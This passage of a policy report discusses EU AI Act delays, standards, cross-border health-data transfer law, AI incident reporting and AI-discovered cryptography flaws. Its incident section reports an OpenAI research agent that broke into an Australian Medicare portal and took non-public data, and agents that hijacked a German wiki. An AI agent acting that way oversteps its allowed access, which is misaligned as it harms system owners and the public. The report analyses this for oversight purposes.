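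None of the 47 recitals mentions the United States or trade, but lawmakers would be unlikely to admit a concession there. The content of the Omnibus is better evidence of whether the EU gave in to American pressure. The rules for general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies, so if the EU had been giving in, it would probably have started with those rules. The Omnibus left them in force and gave the AI Office more power over some of the same companies. American pressure may have made European leaders more willing to accept a delay, but the standards were already late and European companies also wanted a delay.

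### The case against the delay

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the high-risk rules while AI was changing so fast, and asked lawmakers to keep the delay as short as possible. According to Uuk, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act.

Much of the harm from the delay falls on the people the high-risk rules are meant to protect. An applicant rejected by a biased program in early 2027 will not have the protection they would have had under the original timetable, and the exemption for existing products could prolong the problem. Companies that prepared for August 2026 also spent money on compliance that their slower competitors could put off.

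The delay may also create a bad incentive. Experts from the companies that must comply help write the standards, so if late standards delay the companies' duties, some of these experts have a reason not to hurry. Smith's account suggests genuine disagreement rather than deliberate obstruction, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the drafting is confidential. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. The request followed a complaint to which the European Commission (2026) had replied, and the Ombudsman found no maladministration.

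The Commission's side argues persuasively that applicants lost less protection from the delay than the dates suggest. If the duties had begun without standards or functioning authorities, enforcement would have varied between member states, and some could not have enforced the duties at all. This argument will be much weaker in December 2027 if the authorities are still not ready.

### Whether this is a race to the bottom

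The Omnibus lowered or postponed several safety requirements, but its recitals do not cite laxer rules elsewhere. Citing them would be the sign of a race to the bottom. The timing was still awkward for the EU, because its speaker warned the United Nations about such a race on 6 or 7 July 2026 and the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July.

The EU delayed its rules for hiring software, medical devices and other ordinary products, where its own companies had more to gain, but kept its rules for frontier models, which are the focus of the AI race that politicians usually describe. The delay therefore looks more like a response to domestic pressure to cut costs than an attempt to win a race against the United States or China, though worry about falling behind both countries is common in the European debate on competitiveness.

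A race would also require other governments to relax their rules in response to the EU, and the cases of Colorado and South Korea don't show this. Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI in August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. South Korea let its AI law take effect in January 2026, after the EU's proposal, though it promised companies at least a year without fines.

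Meanwhile, CEN and CENELEC revised the quality management standard, EN 18286, after the failed vote and approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's decision to list it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. This made it the first standard to bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It covers one of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards.

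EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of its public consultation to that listing. If the risk management standard takes as long after November 2026, it will be ready in late July 2027, about four months before the new deadline. That leaves companies little time to change how they work, and the drafts on bias and data quality are further behind. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission now checks each draft before the public consultation. This may prevent late objections, but it adds a step.

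Countries outside the EU will also adopt these standards. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, and each member must adopt a finished European standard unchanged as its national standard. Seven of the countries are outside the EU: Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Companies there don't have to use the standard, but it will be the national reference text, even in Serbia, which has also joined China's WAICO.

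The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains. With frontier models, this can also benefit people outside the EU, because a developer that sells the same model everywhere has little reason to limit its safety testing to the European release. Companies can more easily make separate versions of hiring software, with a cheaper one for markets outside the EU.

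### How far European and international standards match

JTC 21's standards match those of ISO and IEC more closely on some subjects than on others. JTC 21 is developing a standard on logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does, jointly with ISO and IEC, which lead the work. ETUC reports that, if the Commission approves it, the same text should cover at least part of the Act's record-keeping duty. A company could then build one logging system for use inside and outside the EU.

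Management standards match the Act less well. CEN and CENELEC consulted their members on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, but the standard will not bring a presumption of conformity, because its aims differ from the Act's. The difference is clearest in risk management. ISO's general standard, ISO 31000, deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, which might include a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. JTC 21's draft covers risks to the people an AI system affects and is expressly "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". If nobody notices that a hiring program is biased, the bias may be a small risk to the program's maker but a serious one to applicants.

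A company that sells in both markets therefore has extra work, but it does not have to start again. A company whose customers in Asia ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must also meet EN 18286 to use the presumption in Europe. This means finding the gaps, writing further procedures and records, and keeping both sets up to date. The British standards body's sales page, BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), says that such a company can use a mapping between the Act's duties and its existing system. The documents are cheap, with DIN selling the draft on risk management from €173.40. Staff time and audits cost far more, and these costs weigh most on small firms, which have fewer sales to cover them.

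Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, and call harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". A standard is even more efficient for a company with customers on several continents if the same compliance work counts in every market. The EU could have had such a standard sooner by accepting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, but that standard did not meet the requirements of the AI Act.

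## Moving personal data across borders

Common standards are of little use to testers who cannot get the data they need. AI developers often move personal data between countries, for example when they collect training text in one country and train a model in another, or when staff abroad review users' conversations. Evaluators need to do this less often. The institutes in the Network mostly used public benchmarks, written prompts and simulated tools in their joint tests, so privacy law hardly affected the work. Medical AI is an exception because a model that works well on one country's patients may do badly on patients elsewhere, and testers can detect this only by using real patient records.

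Suppose hospitals in Lyon, Boston and Shanghai want to test a model that predicts heart failure. Each has the records of 12,000 patients, with codes in place of names, and the hospitals want to pool these records in one database. All three legal systems mainly restrict data going out, so the hospitals' options depend on where they put the database and who can read it.

### From Lyon to Boston

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally treats coded records as personal data if someone can still trace them to patients. Lyon needs a legal ground for using them in research, such as the patients' explicit consent, and a separate ground for sending the records outside the EU.

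The simplest legal ground for sending personal data out of the EU is an adequacy decision, a formal finding by the European Commission that another country's protection of personal data is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Data can then go there without further permission. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States, which put the EU-US Data Privacy Framework into effect, covers only American organisations that publicly commit to a set of privacy principles. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 had done so by November 2026.

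Boston's hospital may not be able to join the framework, which is open only to organisations under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation. That leaves out many non-profit hospitals and universities. If Boston can't join, Lyon would probably use standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made terms from the European Commission that bind the recipient to European protections. Lyon would also have to check that American law allows Boston to comply with those terms.

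The framework relies on American oversight of both companies and intelligence agencies. The FTC can act against companies that break their commitments. President Biden's 2022 executive order limits the intelligence agencies to surveillance that is necessary and proportionate. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain through a national privacy regulator. An official in the US intelligence community investigates first, and the person can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the Justice Department. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a watchdog for the intelligence agencies, reviews how well this works.

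### American oversight since 2025

In January 2025 Trump removed the PCLOB's three Democratic members. That left one member, too few for the board to take on new projects, according to Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and in May a district judge ruled that Trump had removed them unlawfully (Bloomberg Law, *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned*, 2025). An appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended the ruling in July. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about whether the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

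The Supreme Court sided with Trump on 29 June 2026. The same day, the privacy group noyb called on the Commission to withdraw its adequacy decision. noyb's chair, Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended both earlier EU-US arrangements. The group's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 places where the adequacy decision relies on the FTC, and points out that EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. The group adds that the Data Protection Review Court's independence depends on an executive order, which Trump can change at any time.

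The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, asked the Commission in July to review the framework. EU and US officials defended the framework at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said that FTC commissioners could still enforce companies' commitments, and that few complaints would reach them because complaints go first to the company, an independent dispute body and an arbitrator. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government surveillance, and did not affect other ways of transferring data, such as contractual clauses.

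The regulator's independence matters under EU law, and a regulator is less independent when the president can dismiss its members at will. This is true even if the regulator goes on doing the same work, and Greenstein may be right that little has changed in practice.

### Latombe v Commission

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had already asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior authorisation. Because he sued directly instead of going through a national court, he also had to show that the decision affected him personally (EU Law Analysis, 2025).

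The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found sufficient guarantees of the review court's independence, including a rule that the Attorney General can remove its judges only for cause. It also held that agencies do not need prior authorisation for bulk collection if a court can review it afterwards.

The judges assessed the decision on the facts of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it. The later removals of PCLOB members therefore did not affect the judgment, which does not settle whether American data protection is adequate today.

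Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. According to the notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, he wants it to annul the adequacy decision or, failing that, to send the case back to the General Court. ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026) reports that the Court has allowed Microsoft to join the case in support of the Commission. The Court had not ruled by 19 November 2026. Schrems's team was drafting a separate challenge but had not filed it. The Commission is due to evaluate the framework again in 2027. An observer quoted by Kroet noted that the Court of Justice has struck down every EU-US adequacy decision it has examined.

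If it strikes down a third, the effect on Lyon will depend on the reason. Lyon could still use the contractual clauses after a ruling about the FTC, but a ruling about surveillance would threaten them too, because they rely on the same American limits on intelligence agencies.

### From Boston to Shanghai

American restrictions on foreign access to data depend on the destination. A Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April 2025 covers commercial deals that would make large amounts of Americans' sensitive data accessible to six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers such deals with companies based in those countries or with at least half their ownership there, and with foreigners who live there or work for those companies or governments. The Justice Department's *Data Security* describes the measures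 as "effectively export controls".

The thresholds, which the Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) sets out, vary with the type of data:

| Data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
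| Health | 10,000 people |
| Finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The count covers all deals with the same foreign party in the previous twelve months. A data set that mixes categories is subject to the lowest threshold that applies. No minimum applies to location data from listed government sites, or to data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

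Boston's 12,000 records are over the limit, and removing the names makes no difference, because anonymised and encrypted data count too. European law is looser on this point, since the GDPR does not apply to data that are truly anonymous. Whether Boston can share the records then depends on the arrangement:

- If Shanghai pays for the records or for access to them, the rule forbids the deal.
- If Boston hires Shanghai to analyse them, it must take security measures that prevent Shanghai from linking the data to individuals, and commission an independent audit every year.
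- If the hospitals simply do research together, with no payment or other valuable consideration, the rule generally does not apply.
- If a federal grant or contract directs or authorises the transfer, the arrangement is exempt.

The rule also forbids the second arrangement if the records include the genomes of 100 or more patients. Boston could apply for a licence, but the department starts from a "presumption of denial".

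Universities have to advise their staff on these distinctions. Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program* tells researchers to check before they give foreign collaborators even remote access to a sensitive database, so storing the records in the United States does not avoid the rule. The University of Rochester calls the exemptions narrow and notes that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, has a separate policy against sending human tissue samples to countries of concern.

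Sending the records through Lyon would not help either. If Boston sold or licensed them to Lyon, it would have to make Lyon promise not to resell them to Shanghai or give Shanghai access, so the American records could not go into a database that all three hospitals can read.

The Department of Justice's reasons are mainly about espionage. *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) cites journalists who obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker and used them to follow tens of thousands of military and security officials. The department argues that AI makes such data more dangerous by helping governments pick out individuals, and it also wants to stop rivals from using the data to develop AI. The argument is stronger for location data than for coded heart records. The department answers that even anonymised data can identify people once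 someone has collected enough of it.

### Out of Shanghai

China's privacy law of 2021 classes health records as sensitive. Shanghai usually needs each patient's separate consent to send them abroad, and beyond a certain number it also needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The regulator set the present thresholds in its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows* of March 2024. For organisations that do not run critical infrastructure, they are:

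| Data sent abroad since 1 January | Requirement |
|---|---|
| "Important data", in any amount | Security assessment |
| Sensitive data on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Other personal data on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Other personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
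| Other personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | None of these |

"Important data" are data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public health. Exporters need not treat their data as important unless the authorities have told them to, either directly or in a published notice.

For a security assessment, the sender in Shanghai first studies the risks itself, then submits its findings and its contract with the recipient to the regulator. The regulator considers whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data are, and whether the recipient and the law of its country would protect the data. Approval lasts three years.

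Shanghai's 12,000 records need an assessment before they can go abroad because they exceed China's threshold of 10,000. A set of 9,000 could go under a standard contract. The American threshold for health records is also 10,000, but transfers above it can be banned rather than reviewed.

The provisions exempt some transfers altogether, such as those needed to book a hotel for a customer, manage staff or protect someone's life in an emergency. Free-trade zones can list the data that still need checks and exempt the rest. Data from international academic cooperation are also exempt, but only if they contain no personal information or important data, so the exemption does not cover patient records. Genetic data are subject to further rules.

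Lyon could also send its own records to Shanghai. The European Commission has made no adequacy decision for China, so Lyon would probably need contractual clauses and would have to judge whether they would still protect the records, given Chinese law on government access to data.

### Testing without a shared database

The hospitals could pool the records in Boston if the Lyon hospital uses the clauses and the Shanghai hospital passes its assessment. The Justice Department's rule restricts only access from China, so it leaves the Boston hospital free to receive Chinese data. Researchers in Shanghai could read the pooled records if the collaboration stayed non-commercial, but a payment or a licensing deal could put the Boston hospital in breach of the rule.

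A safer method is to send the model to each hospital, run it there and share only overall results, such as the proportion of heart failures it predicted. No patient's record would cross a border. But the hospitals would have to agree on every step beforehand, because separate runs of the same test can give different scores, as they did in the Network's first joint test. It would also be harder for them to study the model's mistakes together, since that often means looking at individual patients' records.

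### The proposed changes to European data law

A companion proposal to the Digital Omnibus that delayed parts of the AI Act would amend the GDPR. The Commission wanted to confirm that companies may use personal data to train, test and validate AI on the ground of "legitimate interest". This ground does not require consent, but a company must weigh its interest against people's rights. The GDPR's other duties, such as transparency and using no more data than necessary, would still apply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*.

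The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the people it described. Boston might then have been able to treat Lyon's coded records as outside the GDPR if it had no access to the key.

IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected to the revised definition of personal data because a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". Member states dropped the new definition from their first draft. They also removed a broader definition of scientific research, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, which welcomed the changes on behalf of digital rights groups.

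The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they would keep the present definition of personal data, add wording on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and make AI training easier. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The GDPR applies unchanged until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

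The member states' position has critics on both sides. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes it as opening up personal data for AI training at the expense of privacy. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had argued in June that the member states were giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings of the law had made reform necessary.

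Making it legally easier to train AI on personal data would do little for the three hospitals. Health data need a legal ground in addition to legitimate interest, and permission to use data in Europe does not include permission to export them.

### Whether deregulation helps data move

Supporters of lighter rules can point to China. Until March 2024, an organisation there needed a security assessment once it had exported ordinary personal data on 100,000 people. The threshold is now 1 million, which means many transfers no longer need an assessment.

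The opposing argument is that transfers depend on trust. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, argues that businesses and citizens invest and trade where protections are dependable and enforcement is predictable. The history of EU-US transfers supports this. The Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbour arrangement in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, because of American surveillance law and the lack of legal remedies for Europeans. Each time, thousands of companies lost their legal basis for moving data.

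Both arguments are right, but they concern different rules. Reducing exporters' paperwork can help data move, but weakening the bodies that supervise recipients can lead a court to stop the transfers. The removal of members from the PCLOB threatens transatlantic transfers more than the repeal of Biden's AI order does, although it was not deregulation in the usual sense, since it lifted no duty from any company. The EU cannot remove that threat by loosening the GDPR, because its treaties require independent oversight and, as Schrems points out, every member state would have to agree to change them.

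Most of these obstacles also have little to do with AI policy. The two annulments were about surveillance, and *Trump v. Slaughter* was about the president's power over federal agencies. The Justice Department's rule goes back to a national emergency that Trump declared in 2019 and an order that Biden signed in 2024. Only the GDPR proposals have AI development among their main aims, and they are not yet law. The three hospitals would face nearly the same restrictions if American AI policy had not changed in January 2025.

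The United States and China have also kept security rules on data transfers while promoting openness in AI. The Trump administration wants the world to use American AI, but it brought Biden's data rule into force on the planned date. China founded WAICO partly to create an open environment for AI development, but sending Shanghai's 12,000 records to a hospital in Kazakhstan, a WAICO member, would require the same assessment as sending them to a hospital in Boston.

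There is only weak evidence that these restrictions reflect a security dilemma, in which each country restricts data transfers because the other has. China's rules came first and apply to every destination, and the Justice Department justifies its own rules as protection against foreign spying, not as a response to China's limits on data exports.

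## Reporting AI incidents and security flaws across borders

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government website. The Australian government did not hear about it for almost three months, although privacy law did not prevent OpenAI from reporting it, since the company found no sign that the agent had read personal data. Governments depend on developers to report such incidents because often only the developer has the logs that show what its model did.

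An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A security flaw is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. When an AI agent finds a flaw and exploits it, the case involves both, and the company's report may reach the people who fix software but not the people who oversee AI.

### What a useful report contains

Suppose a model on sale in thirty countries helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers in one of them. Regulators in the other twenty-nine want to know whether their own hospitals are at risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a good guide to what they would need. Companies that sign it agree to report:

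- when the incident began and ended
- what harm it caused, and to whom
- the chain of events that led to it, and the root cause if known
- which model was involved, and how
- what the company has done about it, and what it recommends that authorities do

A foreign regulator can use the model's name to find out whether anyone in its own country is using the model, and the chain of events to work out whether local hospitals have the same weakness. Knowing how thoroughly the company looked also helps, because "no evidence" of stolen records is reassuring only if the logs would have shown a theft.

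Countries also need common definitions, or an event that counts as an incident in one may not be recorded in another. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or a violation of rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" must involve harm above a certain severity. If an agent breaks into a server and reads some files but hurts nobody, the event might therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definition but not reportable under the EU Act. When one country records many more incidents than another, the difference may be due entirely to their definitions.

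A very broad definition would instead produce more reports than most regulators could read. OpenAI found the Australian breach in a review of "billions" of agent runs. Even if only one run in a million counted as an incident, each billion runs would produce a thousand reports.

### Four reporting schemes

The OECD published a common format for incident reports in 2025. A report in this format has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, the G7's project on advanced AI. Companies began submitting answers in 2025, and the framework was updated in May 2026. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, impose legal reporting duties.

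| Scheme | Who reports | What | To whom, and by when | Whether foreign authorities see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident taxonomy | Anyone who adopts the format | Incidents and hazards | No fixed recipient or deadline | Only if someone publishes or shares the report |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Developers that volunteer | How they manage risks, rather than each incident | The OECD; no deadline for incidents | Yes, the reports are public |
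| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; "without undue delay" | Authorities in the EU may; others only by arrangement |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services; 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No right to see them; the state may pass them to the federal government |

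The European code of practice sets a reporting deadline of 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents (Fortune, 2026). It also sets deadlines of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for deaths.

In the public G7 reports, companies describe how they handle incidents, but foreign governments can't use them to learn of new incidents. The two laws generate reports of specific incidents but keep them mostly confidential. The AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with regulators elsewhere if they have signed an agreement to protect it. A government without an agreement has to rely on the company or the press to learn of an incident.

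In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report under the European reporting duty about an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

In the same article, Fortune wrote that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. That is true of federal law, and SB 53 covers few of them because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into someone else's website would usually not have to be reported under SB 53.

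### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following weeks from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

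| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

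The content of OpenAI's email was better than its timing. The company explained in general terms how the agent got in, listed what the agent had done on the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It also said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or of lasting access to the system.

But OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. This is a normal way to report a flaw, and the agency's technicians were working on a fix before ministers knew about it, but it was a poor way to tell a government that an American company's agent had broken into one of its systems. After staff read the email, the news took another eight days to reach the country's AI Safety Institute.

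None of the four schemes clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. A report under the AI Act would have gone to Brussels, and it is doubtful that the Act covers an internal agent's breach of an Australian server. SB 53 probably did not apply because nobody was hurt. The other two schemes are voluntary, and Australia had no reporting law of its own for AI companies. When reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

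A European-style deadline would have shortened only the last part of the delay, because it runs from the day a company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 12 August, the 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email, and the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have expired 24 days before it. Most of the delay came earlier, while OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. To shorten that part, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they run.

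American legislators had trouble getting information too. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to OpenAI on 2 September that its reply about earlier incidents left out the logs he had requested. According to Fortune, his colleague Pat Ryan said the company had also refused to tell him and Casar whether it knew of similar cases. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach at least three weeks before Casar's complaint.

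By 24 September Albanese had described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached!* that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

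On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Another was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. A new regulator would be able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough qualified people.

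The Australian government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so the details could still change. But Australia is moving towards stricter rules while the US government, a close ally, argues against them, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

Australia published the review's recommendations but withheld its findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Although other governments with similar portals can copy Australia's policy, they can't check their own systems against what the investigators learned.

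### The cryptography disclosure

In the Medicare case, the company told the affected government directly, but late. In December 2026, two companies told their own government about a problem that affects every country.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders cannot judge how prompt the report was or how much of a head start the US government had.

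The public had learned of the problem in pieces. On 2 December the NSA, citing private disclosures by AI companies, urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said his agency had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, but said that questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Britain apparently did not control what it could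 tell others about the discovery.

The incomplete warnings caused confusion. Anthropic had published unrelated research on post-quantum cryptography on 30 November, and many people mixed it up with the warnings. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

### Wide or narrow sharing

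Telling more people about a flaw lets more of them protect themselves, but it also makes it more likely that someone will leak or misuse the information. Suppose each government that knows about a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If five governments know, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If all 193 members of the United Nations know, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁹³, or about 86%. The 1% is invented, but with any similar figure, the chance of a leak rises quickly as the group grows.

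Secrecy also loses value if others can make the same discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses of this kind within months, and their statement points out that "American labs are not the only research labs". It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A government that keeps a flaw secret must therefore assume that its rivals may soon know of it while its friends are still unprotected.

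How much to disclose, and when, also depends on how long the repair takes. Services Australia could fix one portal quickly, and publishing a detailed account after that would have been fairly safe. Replacing cryptography takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Describing the weaknesses early could help attackers for years, but organisations with that much work to do also need the earliest warning.

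The companies and the NSA partly avoided this dilemma by publishing the remedy without revealing the flaw. NIST has already published post-quantum standards, so a bank in Nairobi can start adopting them without knowing what is wrong with its current system. This is the best argument for how the companies and the NSA handled the disclosure.

However, it does not help the bank decide which systems to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) warns that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can knock important systems offline. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it. More people would know the secret, but the cryptographers could tell everyone else which repairs are urgent.

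### Who gains from hearing first

A government that learns of a security flaw first can repair its own networks before others know about it, and can choose which allies to tell. The NSA may have a further advantage because it spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could exploit a weakness in other countries' encryption. There is no public evidence that the agency has exploited these weaknesses, and it did urge others to fix their systems. But outsiders still have to trust it to warn them promptly, even though it has a reason to delay.

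American companies benefit as well. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the NSA's guidance on the day it appeared. Soghoian reports that Cloudflare, another of the eight, said it had been briefed. A foreign competitor without a briefing has to plan its migration using only public hints.

Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to go to Washington first. Both are American, and the NSA has the expertise to check the finding and the secure channels to pass it on. Telling dozens of governments at once would have risked a leak before anyone had prepared. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' cooperation to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six American companies had signed on 29 September.

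The American head start in learning about security flaws may become a formal rule. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering security clearances for people who use AI to study cryptography, and a "first look" at their findings. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers worry about having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether their own infrastructure is secure.

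Restricting findings about security flaws is closer to a security dilemma than most changes in AI rules since 2025. Even if Washington restricts them only to protect its networks, a rival that cannot see them may suspect Washington of keeping them to use in attacks. The rival then has a reason to search for the same flaws in secret. No government has publicly announced such a response.

### What other countries can do

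Countries outside the group can act on the public advice. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that by 4 December the European Commission had said it shared the American concerns, and that Germany's cybersecurity authorities did not rule out earlier deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography.

Governments can also make reporting a condition of doing business, as the EU has done and Australia plans to. This works best for large markets, because a company might leave a small one rather than accept another set of rules. Smaller countries could reduce that risk by copying the EU's definitions and deadlines, so that developers could send the same report to all of them. But a duty to report incidents would not have covered the cryptographic findings, since no AI system had harmed anyone. Governments would need a separate duty to report serious flaws that models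 discover, and the United States might forbid its companies to comply.

Governments can agree to share some of the information that companies cannot disclose. The AI Act already allows confidential exchanges with foreign regulators, and even rivals can set up emergency channels, such as the one for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026. Countries with their own cryptographers and model testers would have more to offer in such exchanges and could check some of the US government's claims themselves.

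The easiest improvement is a staffed contact point that developers know about, with authority to alert ministers and the national AI institute. In Australia, news of OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government could have avoided most of that delay without a new law.

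## Controls on exporting chips and on access to models

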